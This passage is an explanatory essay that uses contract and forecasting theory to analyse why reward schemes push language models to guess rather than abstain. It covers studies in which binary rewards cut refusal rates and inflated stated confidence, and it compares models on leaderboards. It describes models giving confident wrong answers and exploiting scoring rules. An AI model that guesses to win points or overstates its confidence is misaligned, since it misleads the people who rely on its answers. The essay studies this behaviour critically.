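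*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) gives another argument for straight-line contracts. It considers a principal who doesn't know how the results of each action are distributed around their average, and who judges a contract by its worst case. Her average payoff under a straight-line contract depends only on the average result, so it is the same for every distribution she might face. For any other contract with limited liability, some straight-line contract does at least as well in the worst case.

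In *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, Palomino and Prat (2002) let a fund manager choose how risky a portfolio to hold. They found that, under general conditions, the investor should pay a fixed bonus if the return passes a threshold and nothing extra otherwise, rather than a reward that rises linearly with the return. Like binary grading, this contract has only two possible rewards. Barron and colleagues explain that the earlier model restricts the manager to a particular family of risks, whereas theirs allows any gamble with the same average. A two-valued reward can therefore be the right choice when the agent's opportunities to gamble are limited enough.

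For answers to questions, a straight line means that the score changes in proportion to the answer's value to the user. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the scores are 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer. If scores can't be negative, the earlier scheme that gives 75% credit for abstaining has the same effect.

A human agent on such a contract would be expensive, because the principal would owe him three quarters of the full reward every time he declined a task. As the worst possible outcome gets worse, she has to pay him more for every better outcome. Barron and colleagues show that as the potential losses grow without limit, the cost of motivating the agent while keeping him from gambling also grows without limit, and the principal ends up asking for almost no effort. A developer avoids this cost because it rewards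 the model with points instead of money.

### Cautious agents

All these results change if the agent dislikes risk. Suppose the owner of the indebted firm values money by its square root, so that four times as much money is worth only twice as much to him. The safe project gives him 10, which he values at about 3.16. The risky project gives him a 0.3 chance of 100, which he values at 0.3 × 10 = 3. He chooses the safe project, even though his payoff is convex and the gamble pays him three times as much on average.

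In *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004), the economist Stephen Ross proved that no pay schedule makes every risk-averse agent more willing to take risks, although many people had assumed that stock options made managers bolder. An option's convex payoff does encourage gambling, but the contract also changes how rich the agent is and how strongly his wealth reacts to results. A manager who holds many options that are already deep in profit may see his fortune swing with every movement of the share price and become more careful.

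Even an extremely cautious agent would guess under binary grading, however, because a guess can never score worse than an abstention. The cautious owner turned down the gamble only because the safe project gave him something to lose. An agent's attitude to risk starts to matter once errors score less than abstentions. With a penalty of 3 points for an error, a risk-averse model would abstain even when its confidence is somewhat above 75%.

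There is some evidence about models' attitudes to risk. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its average return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. All twelve were risk-averse, but the estimated strength of their aversion varied nearly fourfold. According to these estimates, Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) would choose a portfolio with an average return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% over one with an average return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B) would choose the second.

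The researchers also trained Meta's Llama 3.1 (8B) towards two levels of risk aversion, one close to zero and one much higher, and then gave each version choices it hadn't seen in training. Both came very close to their targets. So a developer can shape a model's attitude to risk as well as the scoring rule.

This evidence is only loosely relevant to guessing. Buchanan and Foster made each model answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, and they studied only portfolios. A model's choice between two investments may also differ from what its training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize its average score, as a risk-neutral agent would, regardless of how the model chooses between investments.

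### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison with the indebted firm is strongest in the arithmetic. In both cases, the decision-maker keeps all of the upside and escapes most of the downside, so its expected payoff exceeds the gamble's true expected value by exactly the expected loss it escapes. The hidden information is also similar. The firm's owners know more than its lenders about which project they will choose, and a model may contain information about its chance of being right that the user can't see in the answer.

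A firm's floor on losses comes from the law and from the limits of people's wealth. Sappington lists bankruptcy clauses, terms that allow a party to break a contract, and company charters that limit a shareholder's loss to the value of the shares. A footnote in *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) adds that limited liability reflects the usual case, where the principal has "deeper pockets" than the agent and can bear a loss more easily.

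The legal floor is also useful. Jensen and Meckling point out that if every shareholder of a large company were liable for all its debts, each would have to keep track of those debts and of how rich the other shareholders were. It can be cheaper for creditors to accept the risk and charge a higher interest rate. Jensen and Meckling write that limited liability "does not eliminate the basic risk, it merely shifts it".

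None of these reasons, including the law and the agent's poverty, applies to a training score, which can be as negative as the developer likes. The floor in training is mostly a choice about scoring, and a developer can change it without anyone's consent, so the problem is easier to solve than the one lenders face.

A model also has no wage to negotiate. Sappington's agent will sign only if he expects to do at least as well as he would elsewhere, and his rent is money the principal would rather keep. A model can't refuse its training or use its points elsewhere. Much of economists' work on contracts is about finding the cheapest one an agent will accept, so it has little to offer here. The part of the theory that does apply to models is about which actions a given set of payoffs encourages.

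Lenders set the interest rate before they lend, so they can charge for the gambling they expect. Users of a language model don't have this defense. If they can't tell its guesses from its knowledge, they have to trust every answer less, including the correct ones.

It is also uncertain how closely a trained model follows incentives described to it. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) gave models a choice between keeping a reward and paying to uncover a hidden danger to another agent. In one experiment, he varied the cost of uncovering the danger and the model's share of the team's reward, which together determined whether helping benefited the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched from not helping to helping almost exactly where the theory predicted.

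Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, helped the other agent in 46.3% and 97.9%, respectively, of the decisions in which helping lowered their own payoff. Both had correctly identified which choice gave them the higher payoff, and in their written reasons they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first. The experiment stated the payoffs in the prompt and didn't use them to train the models. A developer who only tells a model that it will lose 3 points for a wrong answer therefore can't assume that it will act like a profit-maximizing agent.

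### Bounded rewards in AI research

Some AI researchers have borrowed the term limited liability for their own models. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), the agent is a paid contractor who chooses which language model to use on a client's task and how much computation to spend. Limited liability has its usual meaning there because it concerns payments between two parties.

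Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, apply the idea of limited liability to a language model's reward. The principal is whoever supplies the reward, the agent is the model, and the contract is the rule that scores each response. Scores must lie between 0 and an upper limit B, a restriction they call "Limited liability / bounded incentives". They chose this restriction, which neither law nor poverty imposes, because very large rewards can push a model so far from its original behavior that it earns high scores with poor or incoherent text.

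They prove that the best reward within those limits has only two values. A response gets B if it is worth more to the user than a threshold and 0 if it is worth less. The threshold for each prompt is the average value of the responses the model ends up giving to it.

Exaggerating helps because the method also penalizes a model for moving away from its original behavior. In the paper's example, a model gives a politically slanted response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the slanted response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Using those values as rewards raises the share of neutral responses to only 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%.

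Unlike binary grading, this rule can reward abstention. If the model's responses to a prompt do the user more harm than good on average, the threshold is below zero. "I don't know" is worth zero to the user, so it is above the threshold and earns the full reward, the same as a right answer. If the average is positive, "I don't know" earns nothing. Two-valued rewards with a floor of zero can therefore favor abstaining. But the result assumes that the model can adjust to the score of each response. It doesn't cover a model that is unsure whether its answer is right, which is the case that matters for guessing.

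With partial credit for abstaining, a score bounded between 0 and 1 can represent any confidence threshold, but the bound matters when errors are very harmful. If a wrong answer harms the user 3 times as much as a right answer helps her, abstaining should earn 0.75, and a right answer earns 0.25 more. If it harms her 99 times as much, abstaining should earn 0.99, and a right answer earns only 0.01 more. Nearly the whole range of the score then separates errors from abstentions, which leaves little to reward the model for learning the answer.

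## What outcome-only training does to trained models

Binary grading gives a guess a better average score than "I don't know", but this doesn't show how far training moves a real model towards guessing. The most direct test is to train a model on right-or-wrong rewards and compare its behavior before and after. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) made this comparison for abstention, using unanswerable questions, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) made it for stated confidence. Both papers used small open-weight models.

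### Questions with no answer

Shi and colleagues trained two base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two models that had already learned to follow instructions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers used about 40,000 competition math problems with known answers and scored the models' responses by binary grading. Each problem ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but under this grading the models never gained by abstaining.

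The researchers then gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions. Two sets came from earlier studies: 600 math word problems and 1,032 factual questions, such as "where are all aliens located?" For the third, they had OpenAI's o3-mini make competition problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact or adding an impossible condition. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 87% of the edits had worked. All 246 edited problems in the final test passed a human check.

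In one of the edited problems, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive whole numbers, and the average of the rest is 35 and 7/17. The problem no longer gives enough information to work out which number was erased. A model trained on right-or-wrong rewards assumed without basis that the set had 18 numbers, and answered 37.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The refusal rate fell for all four models on all three sets, in some cases by more than 80%. Each cell in the table below shows the refusal rate after this standard training, followed by the rate after a different training run in which Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave 1 point for "I don't know" on those.

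| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 81% | 1% / 94% | 1% / 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 2% / 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% / 79% | 1% / 70% | 0% / 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 4% | 16% / 35% | 0% / 1% |

The near-zero refusal rates after standard training are what binary grading should produce. But the models seldom refused even before training, when their refusal rates, averaged over the three sets, were between 0 and 20%. The scoring also counted a refusal only if the model's final answer was exactly "I don't know", so a model that wrote "cannot be determined" counted as having answered.

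The fall may have another explanation. Every problem in the standard training set had an answer, so the models may have learned to treat all problems as solvable rather than to guess when unsure. Both habits would produce the same results on these tests.

### What the unanswerable problems teach

Mixing in unanswerable problems somewhat lowered accuracy on solvable ones. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy dropped from 90% to 85%. Most changes across five sets of solvable problems were no larger than that, and Llama improved slightly on one set. The biggest losses, of 3 to 10 percentage points, were on a 2023 competition with only 40 problems.

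The mixed training still uses binary grading and doesn't penalize wrong answers, but "I don't know" is now sometimes the correct answer. If u is the chance that a problem has no answer and p, as before, is the chance that the model's best answer is right, abstaining scores u on average and answering scores p. Abstaining is therefore better only when u is larger than p. When a problem clearly has an answer, u is close to zero, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. The training rewards a model for spotting flawed problems but leaves the incentive to guess on hard problems that have answers unchanged.

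This arithmetic also suggests why a larger share of unanswerable problems does more damage. If half the problems had no answer and the model couldn't tell which, u would be 50% and p could be at most 50%. Abstaining on everything would then score at least as well as answering. When Shi and colleagues raised the share to half, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's fell from about 36% to 25%. Some of that loss may reflect having fewer solvable problems to learn from. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy stayed between 50% and 53% at every share.

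Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable, but its refusal rate reached about 90% when the share was 30%. A likely reason is that it almost never said "I don't know" at the start of training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that a model sometimes gives, so it has few chances to strengthen a rare one.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the mixed training teaches models to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, because the refusals carried over from math to factual questions. This conclusion goes beyond what they tested. Nobody knows where all aliens are located, so a model can decline that question just by noticing that something is wrong with it. None of the three sets tests whether a model will decline a reasonable question, such as one about a stranger's birthday, when it doesn't know the answer.

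### Confidence on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with a version of GRPO on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two different paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with each question, including both relevant paragraphs in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest. The model earned a reward only when its answer matched the key exactly. They asked for its confidence only in tests after training, so stated confidence never affected the reward. They use this model as a baseline for their own reward, which scores stated confidence.

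Calibration error is the gap between average stated confidence and accuracy within a group of answers with similar confidence, averaged over all the groups. An error of 0.53 means an average gap of 53 percentage points. The six other tasks in the table include trivia, science and math.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 93% |
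| HotpotQA, after training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 100% |
| Six other tasks, before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 93% |
| Six other tasks, after training | 53.9% | 0.46 | 100% |

The last column, which Damani and colleagues don't give, is the sum of accuracy and calibration error. This sum equals a model's average stated confidence if the model is overconfident in every group of answers. By this measure, average confidence rose from about 93% to almost 100% on both kinds of task. Calibration error fell on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose by 23 points, while confidence could rise by only about 7. The fall is therefore not evidence against the idea that binary rewards make models overconfident. On the other tasks, accuracy barely moved, so the extra confidence made calibration worse.

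A developer who checked calibration only on the training task would therefore conclude that binary rewards had improved it. Damani and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained the model on 15,000 math problems. Calibration error on math fell from 0.39 to 0.26 as accuracy rose, but on other subjects the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual result grew from 0.46 to 0.49.

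This experiment is weaker evidence about guessing than the one on unanswerable questions, because it measured confidence rather than abstention. Binary grading does nothing to keep stated confidence down, but it doesn't directly imply that confidence will rise. Perhaps confidence rose because training reinforced reasoning that settled on a definite answer, and the model was just as definite when the researchers asked it to state its confidence as a number.

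Binary rewards made the model somewhat more overconfident on the other tasks. Its confidence was already 40 points too high before this training, and 46 points too high afterward.

### Guessing in commercial models

AI companies don't usually publish the rewards they train with, so outsiders can't run the same before-and-after test on commercial models and can only compare finished ones. Shi and colleagues cite the system card OpenAI released with o3 and o4-mini in 2025 as evidence that models trained to reason at length tend to hallucinate more than other models. That comparison is suggestive, but these models differ from others in more than their rewards.

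More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that Artificial Analysis later added to its index. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with more wrong answers than right ones scores below zero. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test that November, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the 40 models then listed scored above zero, and attributed Gemini's lead mainly to its accuracy.

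By November 1, 2026, the top net score had risen to 54. In the meantime, Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions that models found too easy and questions it had made public, and had corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version, so these changes are unlikely to explain the rise.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. When Astra didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and abstained or answered partially the rest of the time. For the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, the figure was 55%. Both OpenAI models therefore guess more often than not when they don't know the answer.

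Other companies' models guess far less. In its November 1 results, Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, and Gemini 4 Carbon to 11%. For Claude Fable 5.1, the published scores imply about 69%. This gap suggests that right-or-wrong rewards don't make heavy guessing unavoidable. The companies must be doing something differently, but the scores don't show whether the difference is in the reward, the training data or the instructions they give the finished model.

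This rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless, so interpreting the rate also requires knowing the model's accuracy.

A model can become more accurate while also giving more wrong answers. On September 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the share of failures that were wrong answers also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Because right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points, the net score (right minus wrong) didn't change. The new model would score 1.8 points higher than the old one under binary grading, but 3.6 points lower with a penalty of 3 points for each error.

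OpenAI's upgrade from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra went the other way. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (September 9, 2026) reports that the share of failures that were wrong answers fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose by 4 points. A company can therefore make a new model guess much less without losing accuracy, if the model's knowledge also improves. These figures come from the older set of questions, so we can't use them to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra, at 59%, guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did.

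Guessing isn't always a fault. At the launch in 2025, Artificial Analysis argued that a model should never make up facts, but that trying something that might fail can be useful in work such as writing new software features. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, so a failed attempt does little harm, but someone who asks when an event happened often has no quick way to check the answer.

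### Errors that begin in pretraining

Pretraining is one rival explanation for the errors. The most precise version of this explanation is a proof by Kalai and colleagues about facts that appear only once in the training text. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea for estimating how much remains unseen.

Suppose the training text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. A mention removed at random has a 20% chance of being the only one for that person, in which case the remaining 999 don't include the date. A new birthday question drawn from the same source is in much the same position as the removed mention, so about 20% of such questions should concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. If the model names a date for these people anyway, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so its overall error rate should be at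 least about 20%.

The argument depends on the model naming a date. A base model usually does, because people who write about birthdays usually give one. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate its training text poorly. The bound therefore applies to base models and does not limit what later training could achieve.

If pretraining alone explained the errors, they would be concentrated among rare, arbitrary facts, and reinforcement learning would barely change how readily a model abstains. Some evidence fits this explanation. Artificial Analysis (2026) observed in June that accuracy on AA-Omniscience is strongly related to size among models with public weights, as expected if larger networks retain more of their training data. The low refusal rates and high stated confidence that both research groups found before training also point to pretraining,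 at least for the base models.

But pretraining can't explain why refusals fell further once training with right-or-wrong rewards began. Refusals also fell on flawed math problems, where a model could find the flaw by reasoning, without recalling a rare fact. Pretraining appears to account for most of the false beliefs and much of the initial confidence, while the rewards help explain why later training doesn't teach models to withhold answers when unsure.

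### Raters who prefer confident answers

Human feedback is another possible cause of overconfidence, because people may prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one, especially when they can't check either. Damani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning.

The problem persisted in both experiments even though a program did the grading, which suggests that human raters aren't the main cause. Shi and colleagues used a fixed rule to compare each answer with the key, and Damani and colleagues did much the same. Both groups also included the base model Qwen2.5-7B, which hadn't yet been trained on human feedback, so raters can't have caused the changes in that model.

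Human raters could still matter in commercial products, which are often trained with both program graders and human raters. Either would produce a high rate of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, so the published scores can't be used to tell which one is responsible. An experiment could test this by training copies of one base model, some graded by a program and others by human raters, and comparing how often each copy abstains.

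### Models that misjudge what they know

A model might also guess because it overestimates its chance of being right. If so, the reward is a minor part of the problem, and changing it would achieve little until the model's estimates improved.

The stated confidences in Damani and colleagues' experiment seem to support this. If the model's confidence were informative, a randomly chosen right answer would usually have a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On HotpotQA, counting ties as half, the right answer had the higher confidence 54% of the time before training and 50% afterwards, which is no better than chance.

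Yet the trained model's word probabilities did contain information about which answers were right. A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, and Damani and colleagues averaged these probabilities over the words of each answer. Right answers had a higher average than wrong ones 72% of the time on HotpotQA and 60% of the time on the other tasks. The averages were far too high to use directly as confidence levels, because the model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before writing it. But they ranked the answers much better than the model's stated confidence did. This is what one would expect if training had never rewarded the model for reporting this information.

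The two SimpleQA runs with GPT-5-mini also suggest that some models can predict fairly well which questions they will answer correctly. The model was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer in the first run, compared with roughly 9% of those it answered only when told to guess. If its choice of questions had been unrelated to whether it could answer them correctly, the two rates would have been about the same.

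Even so, GPT-5-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered in the first run. Either it answered even when it estimated its chance of being right at less than 50%, or its estimates were too high. A penalty for wrong answers could correct the first fault, but the second would remain until the model learned to estimate its chances better.

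## Leaderboards and the problem of telling knowledge from luck

Developers use test scores to help decide which version of a model to release, and companies use them to help choose among different developers' models. But a good score can come from knowledge or from lucky guesses. Investors face the same difficulty when they choose a fund manager, because a few good years may reflect skill or only luck.

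### A fund with no skill behind it

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a manager with no talent can produce the record of a talented one. In the example, a manager named Oz opens a fund with $100 million of investors' money. He sells 111 contracts at the fair price of $100,000 each. Each contract obliges the fund to pay $1 million if an event with a 10% chance, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market, happens by the end of the year. Oz puts the buyers' money and the original $100 million into Treasury bills that earn 4%, so the fund can always pay what it owes.

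In nine years out of ten, the event doesn't happen and the fund grows to about $115.5 million. In the tenth, the fund pays out $111 million, which leaves the investors with about $4.5 million. The average return is close to the 4% that Treasury bills alone would have earned. Oz charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above 4%, which earns him an average of more than $19 million over five years. There is a 59% chance that the event never happens in those five years and nobody finds him out.

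The same method can copy any good record. A manager who knows nothing about investing can make a fair bet that beats the market by 3% with probability 1/1.03 and otherwise wipes out the fund. If he makes this bet every year for ten years, he has a 74% chance of winning every time and ending up with the same record and fees as a manager who really can beat the market by 3% a year. As long as fees can't be negative, he can therefore expect at least 74% of what the skilled manager earns, so any fee schedule that rewards skill also rewards imitation. Better records are harder to copy. The chance is 39% for beating the market by 10% a year over ten years, and 3% for beating it by 20% a year over twenty.

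Paying the manager only at the end doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the market doubles over ten years and the manager of a $100 million fund receives 20% of whatever the fund earns above the market's return. The imitator still has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million, and he loses nothing if the fund fails. Making each manager put his own money into the fund would still leave the imitator's expected wealth at 74% of the skilled manager's, and he could cancel his share of the risk by betting against the fund elsewhere.

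Penalties fail because one large enough to keep out a risk-neutral imitator also keeps out the skilled manager. Suppose each manager has to deposit 10 cents for every dollar in the fund and loses the deposit if the fund collapses. The imitator has a 26% chance of losing it, so he will take part only if he earns a fee of more than 3.4 cents when he succeeds. But the skilled manager could have invested those 10 cents himself and earned an extra 3.4 cents, so he wants the same fee.

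Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, derived exact bounds on how much of skilled managers' fees imitators can capture, and found that the amount stays substantial under deferred pay, clawbacks and outright penalties. They concluded that deferral and clawbacks won't end the gaming unless investors can also see managers' positions and strategies. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling*, are more hopeful about a related problem, in which managers with real skill may take hidden risks to look even better for a while. A long-term contract can deter them by changing the payment dates according to performance.

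The argument against penalties doesn't apply to language models. It depends on a skilled manager who has a better use for his deposit and an imitator who can always find a fair bet. A model can't invest its points elsewhere, and a guess is a fair bet only when its chance of being right equals the confidence threshold. A penalty can therefore separate models that know the answer from models that guess. With a penalty of 1 point, a guess with a 25% chance of being right loses half a point on average, while a model that knows the answer loses nothing.

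Rare disasters are closer to Oz's case. If a model makes a dangerous error once in every 1,000 answers, it has a 37% chance of making none on a 1,000-question test. Its record would then look the same as that of a model that never makes such errors.

### Forecasters who know nothing

Economists have found similar limits on testing experts. In their standard example, Alice doesn't know the probability of some future event, and Bob claims that he does. She wants to offer a contract that Bob will accept if he knows the probability and refuse if he knows nothing. Olszewski and Sandroni (2007), in *Contracts and uncertainty*, proved that no such contract exists. If an informed expert would accept a contract whatever the true probability is, an ignorant one has a strategy that makes the contract worth accepting too, even if he judges every contract by its worst case.

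Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, explain the result with an urn containing balls of four colors. Alice pays Bob to name a color that she won't draw, and fines him 100 if she draws it. If Bob knows that there are equally many balls of each color, he has a one-in-four chance of being fined whichever color he names, so he needs a payment of at least 25. An ignorant Bob who names a color at random also has a one-in-four chance of being fined, whatever the urn contains, so a payment of 25 is enough for him too. Raising the fine doesn't help, because the payment has to rise with it.

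A long record may not expose him either. Suppose Alice checks whether Bob's average forecast of rain matches the share of rainy days. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a strategy that always passes. Bob says 50% on the first day. After that, he says 100% whenever his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than 0.5, so after 100 days his average forecast is off by only half a percentage point.

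Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that an ignorant forecaster can pass a calibration test, which checks whether events given each probability happen about that often. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result to every test that rarely fails a truthful expert and uses only the forecasts made and the outcomes that followed. An ignorant forecaster who randomizes the forecasts in the right way is almost certain to pass any such test.

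Alice can do better if she asks more of Bob or knows more herself. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that an ignorant expert can't reliably pass. Such tests require Bob to state a complete theory at the start, including what he would forecast after every possible run of weather. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2006) shows that Alice can discredit a false expert even with limited data if she rules out some theories in advance.

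*Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) shows that Alice can screen out ignorant experts when the set of possible probabilities meets certain conditions related to convexity. A set is convex if it contains every average of its members. Suppose Alice knows that the chance of rain is either 10% or 90%. She could pay Bob 10 if he correctly says whether it will rain and charge him 30 if he is wrong. An expert who knows which of the two it is earns 6 on average. An ignorant one who picks at random loses 10 on average, so he refuses. The contract works because Alice doesn't have to pay anyone for knowing that the chance is 50%, which would be of little use to her anyway.

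Whitmeyer and Zhang keep all the probabilities but let the informed expert learn more. In their example there are two possible outcomes, and Alice pays the expert 250 to name one that won't happen, then fines him 600 if it does. An expert who thinks both equally likely would lose 50 on average. But if he can spend 50 on a test that is right three times out of four, he gains 50 on average. An ignorant expert who can't run the test would lose 50 on average, so he refuses. A penalty for wrong answers could similarly give a model with a search tool a reason to look something up, while leaving a model without the tool better off abstaining.

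### When the tester has the answers

Most of Alice's difficulties disappear on a test with known answers. She sees whether it rained but never learns whether 70% was the right forecast, whereas a benchmark designer can mark each answer right or wrong. She also has to offer terms that suit an expert facing any odds, but the designer can choose questions that a knowledgeable model should be able to answer. The model also can't refuse to take part.

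The number of questions also matters. On a long test, a model that knows nothing is very unlikely to score like an expert, however it randomizes its guesses. On 1,000 four-option questions, a model that picks at random gets about 250 right, and its chance of reaching even 300 is less than one in a thousand.

When a model is only partly ignorant, a longer test makes the reward for guessing more dependable. In the earlier hundred-question example, guessing raised a model's average binary score from 60 to 70. On a test a hundred times as long, guessing would still add 10 percentage points on average, and the model's score would almost always be very close to 70% because good and bad luck would mostly cancel out.

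A model can also score well on calibration without much knowledge. If it gets 70% of a test right, it can give every answer a confidence of 70% and have no calibration error, even if it cannot tell which answers are wrong. To catch this, a tester has to check whether the model gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

### A prize for first place

Even when an error penalty makes a guess worth nothing on average, there can still be a reason to guess if the goal is to finish first. Suppose a model is 5 points behind the leader, whose score is final, with 40 questions left. A right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and the model's best answer to each question has a 50% chance of being right. If it abstains on all 40, it stays 5 points behind. Guessing on all 40 also leaves it 5 points behind on average, but with 23 right and 17 wrong it gains 6 points and takes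 the lead. It has a 21.5% chance of getting at least 23 right.

The model is just as likely to lose 6 points or more, but if only first place counts, finishing 11 points behind is no worse than finishing 5 behind. The prize therefore gives a trailing competitor a convex payoff, much like the indebted owner's shares. A leader has the opposite incentive. If the model were 5 points ahead of a rival that had finished, guessing on the same 40 questions would give it a 21.5% chance of losing a lead it could keep by abstaining.

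Guessing can help the trailing model even when it lowers the average score. If each guess had only a 40% chance of being right, 40 guesses would lose 8 points on average but still give the model a 2% chance of winning. No penalty can remove the incentive to guess entirely. With a 50% chance on each question, the model could guess on just six questions and take the lead by getting them all right, which would happen one time in 64 whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 points or 300.

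Models answer without access to the leaderboard, so the developer is the one gambling. It decides how readily its model guesses and which version to enter. If it trained 20 versions with the same knowledge and let each guess independently on the 40 questions, the best one would gain about 12 points on average. A developer that picked that version and took its score at face value would mistake a lucky gain for an improvement in the model.

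This kind of luck matters less on longer tests, except between close rivals. On a test of 10,000 questions, a model with 4,000 coin-flip guesses left has almost no chance of making up a 500-point gap (5% of the test), but it still has about a one-in-five chance of making up 50 points.

### Contests that reward honest forecasts

Forecasting contests have the same problem, and researchers have studied it in more detail there. Contestants state probabilities, and the organizers usually score them with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best average score by stating what she believes. But she may have reason to state something else if she cares about beating other contestants rather than about her own score.

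Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give a simple case. One forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening, and her only rival reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she estimates her chance of winning at 20%. If she reports 95%, she wins if the event happens, which raises her estimate to 80%. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that forecasters who care about both their score and their rank should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 100%.

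Contestants do this in practice. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, runs one each year on the American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modeled what his competitors were likely to submit as well as who would win each game. He then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest whose winner depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes can always give contestants a strict reason to be truthful. Their solution is a lottery. Each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and the organizers raise or lower it according to how her score compares with the others' average:

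chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (her score − average score of the others).

Suppose the forecasters in the example are graded with a standard score, 1 minus the squared error, which runs from 0 to 1. The first forecaster then believes she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reports 95%, so she now does better by being honest. The lottery works because her chance of winning rises linearly with her score. A linear contract stops an agent from gambling with his results for the same reason.

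These figures also show a drawback of the lottery, which is that it awards the prize almost at random when there is only one event. When there are many events, Witkowski and colleagues instead hold a separate lottery for each and award the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches certainty. The events have to be independent, and forecasters have to believe that they can't learn anything about one event from news about the others.

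A benchmark with thousands of unrelated questions could nearly meet these conditions if models stated a confidence for each answer. But a public ranking decided partly by random draw would be hard to explain to customers, and developers could still advertise whichever result looked best.

### Whether rankings steer developers

This matters only if developers change their models to improve their leaderboard positions. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that they do, but give no measurements of how developers choose between models.

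One experiment tested how a simple check against hallucination would affect four leading models of late 2025, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The check reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced their accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have chosen the version without the check for every model, even though it made more errors.

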